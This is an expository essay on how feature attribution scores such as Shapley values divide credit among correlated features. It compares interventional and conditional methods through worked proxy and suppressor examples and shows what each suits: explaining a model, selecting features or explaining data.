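# Axioms for crediting correlated features: explaining a model, choosing its inputs, or explaining the data

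## Background: how features share credit, and two examples of correlation

Feature attribution methods give each input of a predictive model, called a feature, a score for its importance. In a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will survive, the features might be the patient's age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use a case like this to distinguish global scores from local ones. A global score describes the whole model, so age has a single score, while a local score describes one prediction, so age may have a high score for one patient and a score near zero for another.

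Scores of this kind are easiest to interpret when the features vary independently, which they seldom do in observational data. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) uses the extreme example of height in centimetres and height in inches. Both columns hold the same information, so a model can predict equally well from either. Two common fitting methods, lasso and ridge regression, give the same predictions here, but lasso puts all the weight on one column while ridge splits it evenly between the two. It is not obvious whether the column that lasso drops should get a score of zero or the same score as the other column.

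Researchers have often approached the question by stating axioms, conditions that any sensible score should meet, and deriving a formula from them. Several of these axioms conflict when features are correlated, and which ones seem sensible depends a good deal on what the scores are for.

### Three aims

One use of the scores is to explain an existing model. For example, when a bank's model turns down a loan application, the applicant wants to know which entries on the form counted against them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the applicant needs an explanation of the particular model the bank uses. Engineers have the same aim when they look for bugs or check how sensitive a system is to an input.

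Choosing features for a model is a different task. Suppose a clinic wants to predict a disease from as few blood tests as possible. If two tests nearly always agree, it should pay for only one, and it hardly matters which. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) describe the task in *Shapley values for feature selection* as a search for the subset of features that does best on some measure of performance while keeping down a penalty that grows with the size of the subset. They call a feature redundant if it is independent of the outcome given the other features.

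A scientist who measures the activity of a thousand genes in a group of patients may also fit a model, but only to learn which genes are associated with the disease. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, point out that two highly correlated genes encode the same information about the disease, so the scientist should rank them equally, whereas an engineer would look only at the genes that the model uses. They call the scientist's situation "natural" and the engineer's "model", and combine this distinction with the one between global and local scores to get four kinds of explanation. The loan applicant wants a local explanation of a model, while a patient with a suspicious scan wants a local explanation of nature, because what matters is where the tumour is. Harel and colleagues sorted published methods into a similar grid and found none that gave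 local explanations of the data. They suspect that the question is too hard, because finding out which characteristic of John Doe brought on his stroke means estimating a causal effect in a single individual.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives five possible definitions of what a score of zero should mean. A feature is functionally null if changing it never changes the model's output. It is marginally null if it is statistically independent of the outcome, and conditionally null if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. A fourth definition is based on prediction error, and a fifth counts a feature as causally null if no intervention on it would change the outcome. These definitions can disagree even when features are uncorrelated. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently, each coin is marginally null because it is independent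 of the outcome, but not conditionally null because the two coins together determine the outcome.

### Value functions and the Shapley value

As Harel and colleagues note, most methods that work for any kind of model first assign a value to every subset of the features, then turn those values into one score per feature. The value function, v, assigns the subset values, and by convention it gives the empty subset a value of 0.

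For global scores a natural choice is explained variance. Take the best prediction of the outcome Y that anyone could make from the features in a subset S, and ask what share of the variance of Y it accounts for:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X_S] is the expected outcome given the values of the features in S. The function equals 0 when those features do not help to predict Y and 1 when they determine it. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, use the function to find which uncertain inputs of a physical simulation drive its output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, mention work from 1987 that used a similar function, the R² of a linear regression on the features in S. Catav and colleagues allow a wider family of functions, in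 which the value of S is how much its features reduce the lowest achievable prediction error. With squared error, this reduction is the explained variance, apart from the scale.

The value that a feature i adds to a subset S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). When features are correlated, this value depends heavily on which features S already contains. For example, height in inches adds all the information about height if it is added first, but none if S already contains height in centimetres.

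The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order in which the features could come in. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Returning to the idea later, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With n features, the score of feature i is

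φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave i out and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials look forbidding, but the fraction is just the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. With two features both fractions are 1/2. With three, the added value counts for 1/3 if the feature comes first, 1/3 if it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second.

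Four axioms single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of all the features together.
- Symmetry: if two features add the same value to every subset that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to the value of any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

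*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the short proof that no other formula meets all four in its survey of the field. The proof starts with a game in which a group of features is worth an amount c when all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Features outside the group never add anything, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable and have to share c, so they get equal parts of it. Any value function is a sum of such games, one for each group of features, with amounts that may be positive or negative, so additivity fixes every score.

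That argument depends heavily on additivity, which is the hardest of the four axioms to motivate. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) notes that Shapley values for explained variance are never negative. This needs no extra axiom, because knowing one more feature can never make the best prediction worse.

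### What a missing feature means

A game needs a value for every subset of players, but a trained model generally returns a number only for a complete row of inputs. To define the game and compute its Shapley values, somebody therefore has to decide what the model's output is when only some of the features are known. Chen and colleagues call this step "non-trivial".

The choice can change how credit is split, even for the same model and prediction. Sarpong and Commey use as a running example a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x1 × x2, and a prediction at the point (1, 1). If "missing" means "set to 0", neither feature raises the output without the other, and each gets 1/2. Now suppose that a missing x1 is set to 1, perhaps because 1 is its usual value, while a missing x2 is still set to 0. Adding x1 then doesn't change the output, so x2 gets all the credit.

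With real data, analysts usually fill in the unknown features with values drawn from the data. They can draw these values without regard to the known features (the interventional method) or from their distribution given the known features (the conditional method). The two methods can produce different scores when features are correlated.

The uniqueness theorem therefore settles less than people often think. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list several published methods that all build on the Shapley value but give very different answers, and they conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That goes a little far, since the theorem still holds within any one game. But the four axioms alone can't justify a particular set of scores, so anyone defending the scores also has to defend the value function.

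### Two meanings of "dummy"

The null player axiom is a condition on the game and concerns features that add nothing to v. The model dummy axiom is a similar condition on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi state that feature i should get zero if changing it never changes the output of f, whatever the other features are.

The condition on the game and the condition on the model are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses the word "dummy" for both. Kumar and colleagues use it for the condition on the game, and Sundararajan and Najmi use it for the condition on the model. Sarpong and Commey list both conditions, calling the one on the game "dummy" and the one on the model "sensitivity-(b)".

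In a small example from Sundararajan and Najmi, half the credit goes to a feature the model never uses. The model has two inputs, x and y, and returns y². In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is either 1 or 2, equally often. In very rare rows, x and y are both 5, and the task is to explain the prediction for one of these rows. That prediction is 25 and the average is about 2.5, so there is 22.5 of credit to divide. Let the value of a subset of features be the average prediction among rows that match this one on those features, minus the overall average. Only the rare rows have x = 5, and only they have y = 5, so matching on either feature alone gives an average prediction of 25. Each feature is therefore worth 22.5 alone, and the two together are also worth 22.5, so each has a Shapley value of 11.25.

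None of Shapley's axioms fails here. Learning x changes the expected prediction, so x is not a null player in this game, even though it is a dummy in the model. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same observation in a footnote. It treats the axioms as statements about v rather than f, so it finds no contradiction. Chen and colleagues likewise regard the model dummy axiom as a new requirement, which Shapley's theorem neither contains nor implies.

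Conversely, a feature that has the same value in every row of the data adds nothing to explained variance, so it is a null player even if the model would respond strongly to a different value.

Sundararajan and Najmi accept all this and still think the result is counterintuitive. They argue that people want to read the axioms as statements about the model, and that a reading that concerns only conditional averages has no natural meaning. In their example, an auditor checks the fairness of a model that does not use some sensitive feature. If that feature gets a large score, the auditor may well wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. The disagreement is about which function to use when judging whether a feature contributes nothing, and arithmetic cannot resolve it.

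### Two examples: a proxy and a noise-cancelling feature

Two small examples, both with explained variance as the value function, bring out the difficulty in its plainest form.

In Example A the outcome equals one of the features, Y = X1. The other feature, X2, is a proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with X1 but does not appear in the formula for Y. Both features are normally distributed with variance 1. X1 predicts Y perfectly, so v(1) = 1, and adding X2 cannot improve the prediction, so v(1,2) = 1. The best prediction from X2 alone is 0.8 × X2, which accounts for 0.8² of the variance, so v(2) = 0.64. Iooss and Prieur worked through this case for a general correlation, as did Cho and Joseph (2026) in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*.

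Example B has a suppressor, which is the statistical term for a feature that helps only by cancelling noise. In a medical illustration from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model given the patient's age can correct the reading and predict the disease better.

The formal version follows *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). The outcome is a signal, Y = Z. The feature X1 records the signal plus a disturbance, X1 = Z + D, and X2 records the disturbance alone, X2 = D. In the paper, Z is either −1 or 1, but the arithmetic is easier if Z and D are independent normal variables with variance 1. Then the variance of X1 is 2, the best prediction of Z from X1 is X1/2, and the variance of that prediction is 2/4, so v(1) = 0.5. X2 is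 independent of Z, so v(2) = 0. Subtracting X2 from X1 recovers Z exactly, so v(1,2) = 1. The correlation between the two features is about 0.71, close to that in Example A.

With two features there are only two orders, and the Shapley value is the plain average of the added values.

| Order | A: X1 adds | A: X2 adds | B: X1 adds | B: X2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
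| X2, then X1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The general formula that Iooss and Prieur derive for a linear model with two normal inputs returns the same figures for both examples.

Breaking each game into simple ones, as in the uniqueness proof, shows where the Shapley values come from. In Example A, the features are worth 1 and 0.64 separately, a total of 1.64, but only 1 together. The excess of 0.64 is information that both features carry, and the Shapley value subtracts half of it, 0.32, from each. In Example B, the features are worth 0.5 and 0 separately but 1 together. The Shapley value also splits this surplus of 0.5 equally, adding 0.25 to each feature.

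Cho and Joseph consider the result for Example A clearly undesirable, because X2 receives almost a third of the credit even though it is absent from the relationship. If the model being explained is f = X1, then X2 is a dummy in the model, and someone choosing features would have no reason to keep it. X2's score is half the squared correlation, so it rises as the correlation strengthens, and both features' scores approach 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

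A score of 0.32 can also seem too low. X2 alone predicts 64 per cent of the variance, and a researcher who cares about what the data reveal might want X2 to get credit for the full 64 per cent. Credit for an unused proxy is also sometimes welcome. Kumar and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute over such "indirect influence", which some authors find paradoxical and others value as a way to detect redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood where neighbourhood stands in for race. The second group would want race to receive a positive score even when a model uses only neighbourhood.

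In Example B, the objection concerns X2, which has no statistical association with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has such an association. A model using only X2 could predict the outcome no better than by guessing. In the medical version, a doctor who saw a positive score for age might look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease.

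Yet without X2 the explained variance falls from 1 to 0.5, so anyone building the model would want to keep X2, and might reasonably ask why it is credited with only half of what it adds. The best model is f = X1 − X2, which gives the two features weights of equal size, so X2 is not a dummy in the model either. The model's output is exactly Z, which is independent of X2. The model needs X2 as an input so that its predictions will not vary with X2 across the data. Haufe and colleagues think that such cases cast doubt on the notion of a model "using a feature".

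## Explaining the model: an unused feature gets nothing

When the aim is to explain the model itself, we can say that the model uses a feature if changing that feature's value, with the other inputs held fixed, can change the output. This definition answers Haufe and colleagues' doubt about whether it makes sense to speak of a model "using a feature". The model dummy axiom then follows almost by definition. An unused feature played no part in producing the prediction, so it should get no credit, however closely it correlates with features the model does use.

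Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this case from causality in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, and Sundararajan and Najmi make it from axioms. Both arguments lead to scores computed by filling in missing features without regard to the known ones.

### The interventional value function

Let x be the row to explain, x_S its values for the features in S, and X_rest a random draw of the remaining features from the data. The interventional value function is

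v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] − E[f(X)]

To compute it, an analyst takes every row of the data, overwrites the columns in S with the values from x, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the results. The analyst then subtracts the average prediction, so that the empty subset has a value of 0. The Shapley values of this game are called interventional Shapley values, and they add up to the difference between the prediction for x and the average prediction.

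If the model ignores feature i, overwriting column i changes no output in any row, so the feature adds nothing to any subset. A dummy in the model is therefore also a null player in the game, and Shapley's own axiom gives it zero. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that this holds whatever distribution the replacement values come from, as long as it does not depend on the known features. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that only variables that appear in the model matter in this game, so an analyst can save work by leaving the others out.

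One variant draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this variant the clearest, though that is evidence about readability rather than correctness.

### Janzing's causal argument

The dispute began with a popular software package, SHAP. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined its scores in 2017 with the conditional average. That average is hard to compute, so the package approximated it with the unconditional average, on the assumption that the features were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this effort was a mistake, because the unconditional average was already the right quantity.

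Their argument starts with cause and effect in the world outside the model. Suppose that X1, X2 and X3 all affect an outcome Y, and that a hidden common cause makes the three correlated. Someone wants to know how Y would change, on average, if they set X1 to a certain value by hand. They can't find out from the average of Y among cases with that value, because those cases will also tend to have unusual values of X2 and X3, which will account for part of the difference in Y. Setting X1 by hand breaks its link with the other two, which keep their usual joint distribution. Judea Pearl's "do" notation writes the average after setting the value as E[Y | do(X1 = x1)], to distinguish it from E[Y | X1 = x1], the average after merely observing it.

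The next step applies this to a trained model. Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object, such as a patient's actual blood pressure, from the numbers that somebody feeds into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but a user can type in a different number without touching the patient, and only the number affects the output. To find out what the inputs in S contribute, one should therefore set those inputs to their values in x and leave the others to vary as they usually do:

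E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the first term of the interventional value function. Whatever made the true features correlated acted before anyone entered them, so it cannot affect the inputs that the user has set by hand. The analyst therefore needs to know only that the inputs determine the output, as they do in any such program, and does not need a causal diagram of the world.

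The argument is sound if the question is what happens to the output when someone sets an input, but it does not prove that everyone who asks for an explanation is asking that question. The causal language can also mislead. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of ice cream and drowning. A model may predict more drownings when someone enters higher ice cream sales, but ice cream does not cause drowning. In the simplest case they analyse, a feature's effect on the model is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. That result requires, among other things, that there are no unobserved variables, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and the model has learned the true conditional probabilities exactly. To avoid such confusion, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*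 (2022) uses the name "marginal" instead of "interventional".

### Axioms for the model function

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar place without any causal premises. They state their axioms as conditions on the model f, the row x and a second row x′, called the baseline, which supplies the values of missing features. Four of the six are familiar: the model dummy axiom, and versions of efficiency, additivity and symmetry for f. Efficiency now means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models, and symmetry requires equal scores when f treats two features alike and their values are equal in x and equal in x′. The other two axioms are new:

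- Affine scale invariance: the units and zero point of a feature make no difference, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature's value in x never lowers its score.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which gives a subset S of features the value f(x_S, x′_rest) − f(x′). The first term is the model's output on a row that takes the features in S from x and the rest from the baseline x′. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, no other method satisfies all six axioms.

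The proof uses a uniqueness theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where several users divide the cost of a common service. The theorem covers costs that never fall as demand rises, with a baseline of zero demand. To meet these conditions, Sundararajan and Najmi use scale invariance to shift any baseline to zero and flip the sign of any negative feature. They then add a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, and linearity lets them subtract that function's scores afterwards.

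Shapley's theorem takes the value function as given, whereas these six axioms also determine the value function once the baseline is fixed. They leave the choice of baseline open, and that choice can change the scores a great deal. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a linear model includes gender as an input and the baseline is all zeros. Being male gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model and the person are the same. Scale invariance still holds, because it requires the baseline to be recoded along with the feature. Here the baseline stays at zero, so recoding changes it from male to female.

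Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in this freedom. A refused loan applicant can't become younger, so an explanation could use a baseline of the same age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant might change. When no baseline is an obvious choice, they suggest drawing baselines at random from the data and averaging the scores. This average is the interventional Shapley value, as Merrick and Taly also show.

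Averaging preserves the dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity axioms, but symmetry can fail. One example is f = x1 + x2 with independent features that are each either 1 or 2, where X1 is 2 with probability p and X2 is 2 with probability q. At the point (2, 2) the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, so they differ unless p = q. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its mean moves the prediction further from the average. Their reply seems right, because the scores are supposed to explain the difference between the prediction and the average.

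### Unused features under conditional scores

Sundararajan and Najmi's y² model does not use the feature x. The conditional method still splits the credit equally between x and y, while the interventional method gives y the full 22.5.

They worried that an auditor might suspect a fair model. Merrick and Taly give an example of the opposite mistake, where the scores make a biased model look better than it is. A removal company's model recommends all male applicants and no women. In the data, 10 per cent of applicants are women, none of whom is a good lifter, 40 per cent are men who are not good lifters, and 50 per cent are men who are. The average recommendation is 0.9, so for a man who lifts well there is 0.1 of credit to divide between sex and lifting ability. Because all the good lifters are men, learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected recommendation to 1, just as learning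 that he is male does. The conditional method therefore gives 0.05 to each feature, as if the company cared equally about sex and strength. The interventional method gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability.

A feature's conditional score can also fall when an increase in that feature raises the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model f = 100x + y and three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional score of y is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1), so raising y increases the prediction by 1 but lowers the score of y by 24. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so y gets credit for the information it gives about x. The interventional score of y rises by 1.

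They also report a failure of linearity, but this is less convincing. They score y² and x as models with one feature each, then compare the results with the scores for y² + x, which has two. If both features count as players in all three models, the conditional scores do add up.

To see whether such problems arise in practice, Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model by lasso to a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, using 75 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing. The dataset has ten features (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements), and the outcome measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. The model explained 35 per cent of the variance. Only three features had non-zero coefficients: 399 for body mass index, 291 for the fifth serum measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure. The other seven were dummies. Across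 20 patients whose predictions were explained, the conditional method gave these dummies non-zero scores, while Baseline Shapley gave them exactly zero.

Correlation is only part of the reason. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional average from patients who matched the explained patient exactly on the known features. With continuous measurements, the explained patient may be the only match, even on a single feature. All ten features then get the same score, whether or not they are correlated. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to produce this result. Sundararajan and Najmi also tried counting patients within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches, but the scores changed with the width, which they had no principled way to choose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that conditional scores are hard to estimate, but weaker evidence of what they would be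 if estimated well.

Chen and colleagues avoided the matching problem by treating the features as jointly normal. They used a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, with a linear model based on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its interventional score was zero. Its conditional scores were not zero, because it correlates with features the model uses. Unused features can therefore get credit even without exact matching.

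### Linear models and the two examples

For a linear model the interventional score has a short formula. Let f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + … + βnxn, and let μi be the mean of feature i. Bringing feature i into a subset S replaces a random value Xi with the actual value xi in each altered row. The output of that row changes by βi(xi − Xi), which averages out at βi(xi − μi). The other features cancel, so the change is the same for every S and in every order. The Shapley value, as an average of identical numbers, must be

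φi = βi(xi − μi)

that is, the coefficient times the distance from the mean. The derivation never assumes that the features are independent, and their correlations do not appear in the result.

Janzing and colleagues used this formula as the correct answer in their experiments. They simulated normal data with three and with ten features, setting some coefficients to zero. They also took sensor data from a study of human movement, repeatedly picked four of its 561 features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. In 1,000 runs of each experiment, they compared interventional and conditional scores with βi(xi − μi) and found that the interventional scores were closer. This was guaranteed because the formula is the interventional score. The experiments show how much conditional scores can differ from the formula, but they don't establish which score is right.

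In Example A, X2 is a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 with X1, and both have mean 0. Take the model f = x1 and the point (1, 1). The coefficients are 1 and 0, so X1 scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and X2 scores 0 × (1 − 0) = 0. The value function gives the same scores. Since v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(1,2) = 1, X1 adds 1 in either order and X2 adds nothing. The proxy, which received 0.32 of the explained variance, gets no credit here, and would get none even if the correlation were 0.99.

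The result in Example B is harder to accept. X1 is the signal plus a disturbance, X2 is the disturbance alone, and the model is f = x1 − x2. The formula gives X1 a score of x1 and X2 a score of −x2. If the signal and the disturbance are both 1, the row is (2, 1), the prediction is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. X2 gets full credit for cancelling the disturbance in the output, even though it is unrelated to the outcome. Across the data, its scores average about 70 per cent of the size of X1's.

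Critics regard this as a false positive. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the same model and objects that the model's weights make the two features look equally important. Switching to conditional averages would not solve the problem. Wilming and colleagues found that Shapley scores for individual predictions can credit a suppressor under either method.

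For someone who wants to explain the model, though, the score of −1 is correct. Janzing and colleagues argue that Y is the program's output, not a property of the outside world, so it doesn't matter whether X2 is associated with the disease or only with the error in the reading. In the medical version, the model lowers its prediction because the patient is old, and its prediction would change if a clerk entered the wrong age. If age got a score of zero, someone trying to trace that error wouldn't see that age had affected the prediction. The score of −1 would mislead only a reader who took it as a claim about the disease.

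### What a score of zero leaves open

The axiom guarantees that an unused feature gets zero, but a feature the model uses can also get zero. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) shows this with the model f = x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At the point (1, −0.7), the interventional score of X1 is exactly zero because it contributes 0.4 by itself and −0.4 as its half of the interaction with X2.

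Averaging over baselines can have the same effect. Merrick and Taly explained one hour's forecast from a model of bicycle rentals and found that the hour of the day had an average score of 3 rentals, yet it had the largest score of any feature in over 60 per cent of the comparisons with a single baseline. Some of its scores were positive and others negative, so they nearly cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the spread of the scores as well as the mean. To confirm that a model ignores a feature, an auditor would also do better to vary that feature directly or check its scores across many rows.

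### One model at a time

Supporters of the interventional method concede that its scores describe a single model and that an equally accurate model could have quite different scores. In the example of height in centimetres and inches, the linear formula gives zero to the column that lasso drops but credits both columns in the ridge model.

Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, give a higher-stakes example in which young loan applicants have low incomes and older ones have high incomes. One model uses only income, another uses only age, and a third uses both. Their decisions on real applicants are nearly identical, but they respond very differently when income is changed and age is kept fixed. Testing this requires applicants who hardly ever occur, such as young people with high incomes, and ordinary training does little to control a model's output on such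 off-manifold inputs. Sen and colleagues suggest asking an expert to label some of these unusual cases and adding them to the training data.

The bank runs only one of the three models, so the other two don't affect a refused applicant. Sen and colleagues note that a lender may be able to justify using income even where it could not justify using age. The applicant can learn from the interventional score which of the two counted in the decision, but not which better predicts repayment.

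## Explaining predictions under the real data distribution: correlated features share credit

The interventional score measures how the output changes when someone overwrites an input. Another kind of score measures what an observer can infer about the prediction from each feature value. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and a loan officer knows only that an applicant is 22 and that young applicants usually have low incomes. The officer still has good reason to expect a refusal, so this kind of score gives age some of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

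*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) originally gave SHAP scores this meaning. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) kept that definition but dropped the simplifying assumption that features are independent, which is rarely true of real data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argued that an explanation should use only inputs that could occur.

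### The conditional value function

As before, x is the row to explain and x_S its values for the features in S. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)]

The first term is the average prediction among cases that share the known values. The conditional method keeps only the matching rows and leaves them unchanged. The interventional method keeps every row but overwrites some columns. Both methods give scores that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and the two methods give the same scores when the features are independent.

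In Example A, X2 is a proxy for X1, with a correlation of 0.8. The model is f = x1, and the row to explain is (1, 1). The average prediction is 0. Knowing that x1 = 1 fixes the prediction at 1, so v(1) = 1. Given only x2, the expected value of X1 is 0.8 × x2, so v(2) = 0.8. Both values together give v(1,2) = 1. X1 therefore adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.6. X2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.4.

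X2 adds 0.8 to the empty subset, so it is not a null player in this game, and Shapley's axiom allows it a positive score. A positive score violates the model dummy axiom, because changing x2 never changes the output. Aas and colleagues, who support the conditional method, write in an appendix that a non-zero score for a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd", yet their definition gives X2 a score of 0.4. The remark and the score are compatible only if "influence" includes changing what an observer expects.

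The difference in meaning is clearer for the row (0, 1). X1 is at its mean, so the prediction equals the average and both interventional scores are 0. The conditional scores are −0.4 for X1 and 0.4 for X2, because seeing x2 = 1 raises the expected prediction and seeing x1 = 0 brings it back down. The conditional scores describe an observer's changing expectations well, but they are a strange way to describe a program that only returned x1.

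In Example B, X1 is the signal plus a disturbance, X2 is the disturbance alone, and the model is f = x1 − x2. At the row (2, 1), the conditional scores are 1 and 0, whereas the interventional scores were 2 and −1. The zero for X2 may appeal to readers who object to crediting a noise-cancelling feature, but it depends on the row. At (0, −1), the signal and the prediction are again 1, but the conditional scores are 0.5 each. X2 alone gives no information about the signal. Once x1 is known, x2 determines how far to correct the estimate based on x1, and at (2, 1) that correction is zero.

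*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) uses a global version of the conditional method, which measures how much each feature reduces the squared error in guessing the model's output. In one simulation, the model is f = 2x1 + x3, and X1 has a correlation of 0.8 with X2, which the model doesn't use. X1 and X2 get conditional scores of 2.72 and 1.28, and interventional scores of 4 and 0. The conditional scores are four times the 0.68 and 0.32 shares of explained variance in Example A, because doubling the coefficient quadruples the variance.

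### Inputs that cannot exist

The main complaint against the interventional method is that it can run the model on unrealistic combinations of features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* gives the example of a model whose features include a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. To explain the prediction for a licensed adult, the method copies the licence into other people's rows, including children's, then runs the model on ten-year-olds with driving licences. The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid the method.

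Frye and colleagues tested how much this matters with simulated data in which they knew what made each outlier unusual. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the points, all the features were close to the same number, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features were close to one of these numbers and the other 15 were close to the other. A standard outlier detector, an isolation forest, classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest scores. By this test, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The conditional method made far fewer errors.

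The interventional errors came from the spliced rows. Copying a few values near 1 into a normal row of values near 0 produces an outlier, even if none of the copied values was unusual in its original row. The detector then flags the new row, and the copied features get credit for the flag.

Defenders of the interventional method reply that the model does return a number for a licensed ten-year-old, and that this number is a fact about the function like any other. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a clerk mistypes an age needs this kind of fact. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* accepts that models extrapolate badly and that data are sparse, but regards these as practical difficulties that analysts can often reduce. The reply also applies to the outlier test. The detector does flag the spliced rows, so the interventional scores describe the detector accurately and are wrong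 only as an explanation of what makes the point unusual in the data.

The reply is sound, but it does not follow that every fact about a function belongs in the explanation of a real prediction. Frye and colleagues add that random splicing is a poor way to study how a function behaves away from the data, because it does not control which unrealistic inputs enter the average. A score may depend mostly on inputs the model will never receive.

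So two models can agree on every real case and still get different interventional scores. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when someone's recorded sex was switched. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people and was equally accurate. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores.

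Someone could therefore remove a sensitive feature from the interventional explanation while hardly changing any decisions. But the zero score is also correct, because the second network had stopped responding to the recorded sex. Conditional scores don't show this kind of difference. Of the three loan models that Sen and colleagues described, one uses income, one uses age and one uses both, yet they make nearly identical decisions on real applicants. Their conditional scores would also be nearly identical, so a refused applicant could not learn from them whether the bank had used age.

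*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* also objects to the conditional method on causal grounds. In Example A, if X1 caused X2, a causal version of the Shapley value would add X1 first and give scores of 1 and 0. If X2 caused X1, the scores would be 0.2 and 0.8. The conditional scores, 0.6 and 0.4, are the average of the two, as if each feature caused the other. The paper concludes that the method treats correlation as causation and is "fundamentally flawed". This is a good argument against reading conditional scores as effects, but a weaker one against the method itself. The scores can be read as measuring only how informative each feature is, and a feature can be informative without being a cause, as a thermometer reading is about the weather.

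### Credit for a feature left out of the model

Chen and colleagues fitted a mortality model with four inputs to NHANES, the US health survey. They computed its conditional scores twice, first with the four inputs as players and then with body mass index as a fifth. In the second calculation, body mass index received credit even though the model does not use it, and the other features became relatively less important.

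The model and its predictions were the same both times, so the scores depended on which columns the analyst listed. In Example A, X1 scores 1 if it is the only feature listed and 0.6 if X2 is listed too. Adding an exact copy of X2 lowers X1's score to 0.47 and gives X2 and its copy 0.27 each, so together they get more credit than X1, the only feature the model uses. This is a fault if the goal is to learn how the model works, since an analyst could keep adding unused columns indefinitely.

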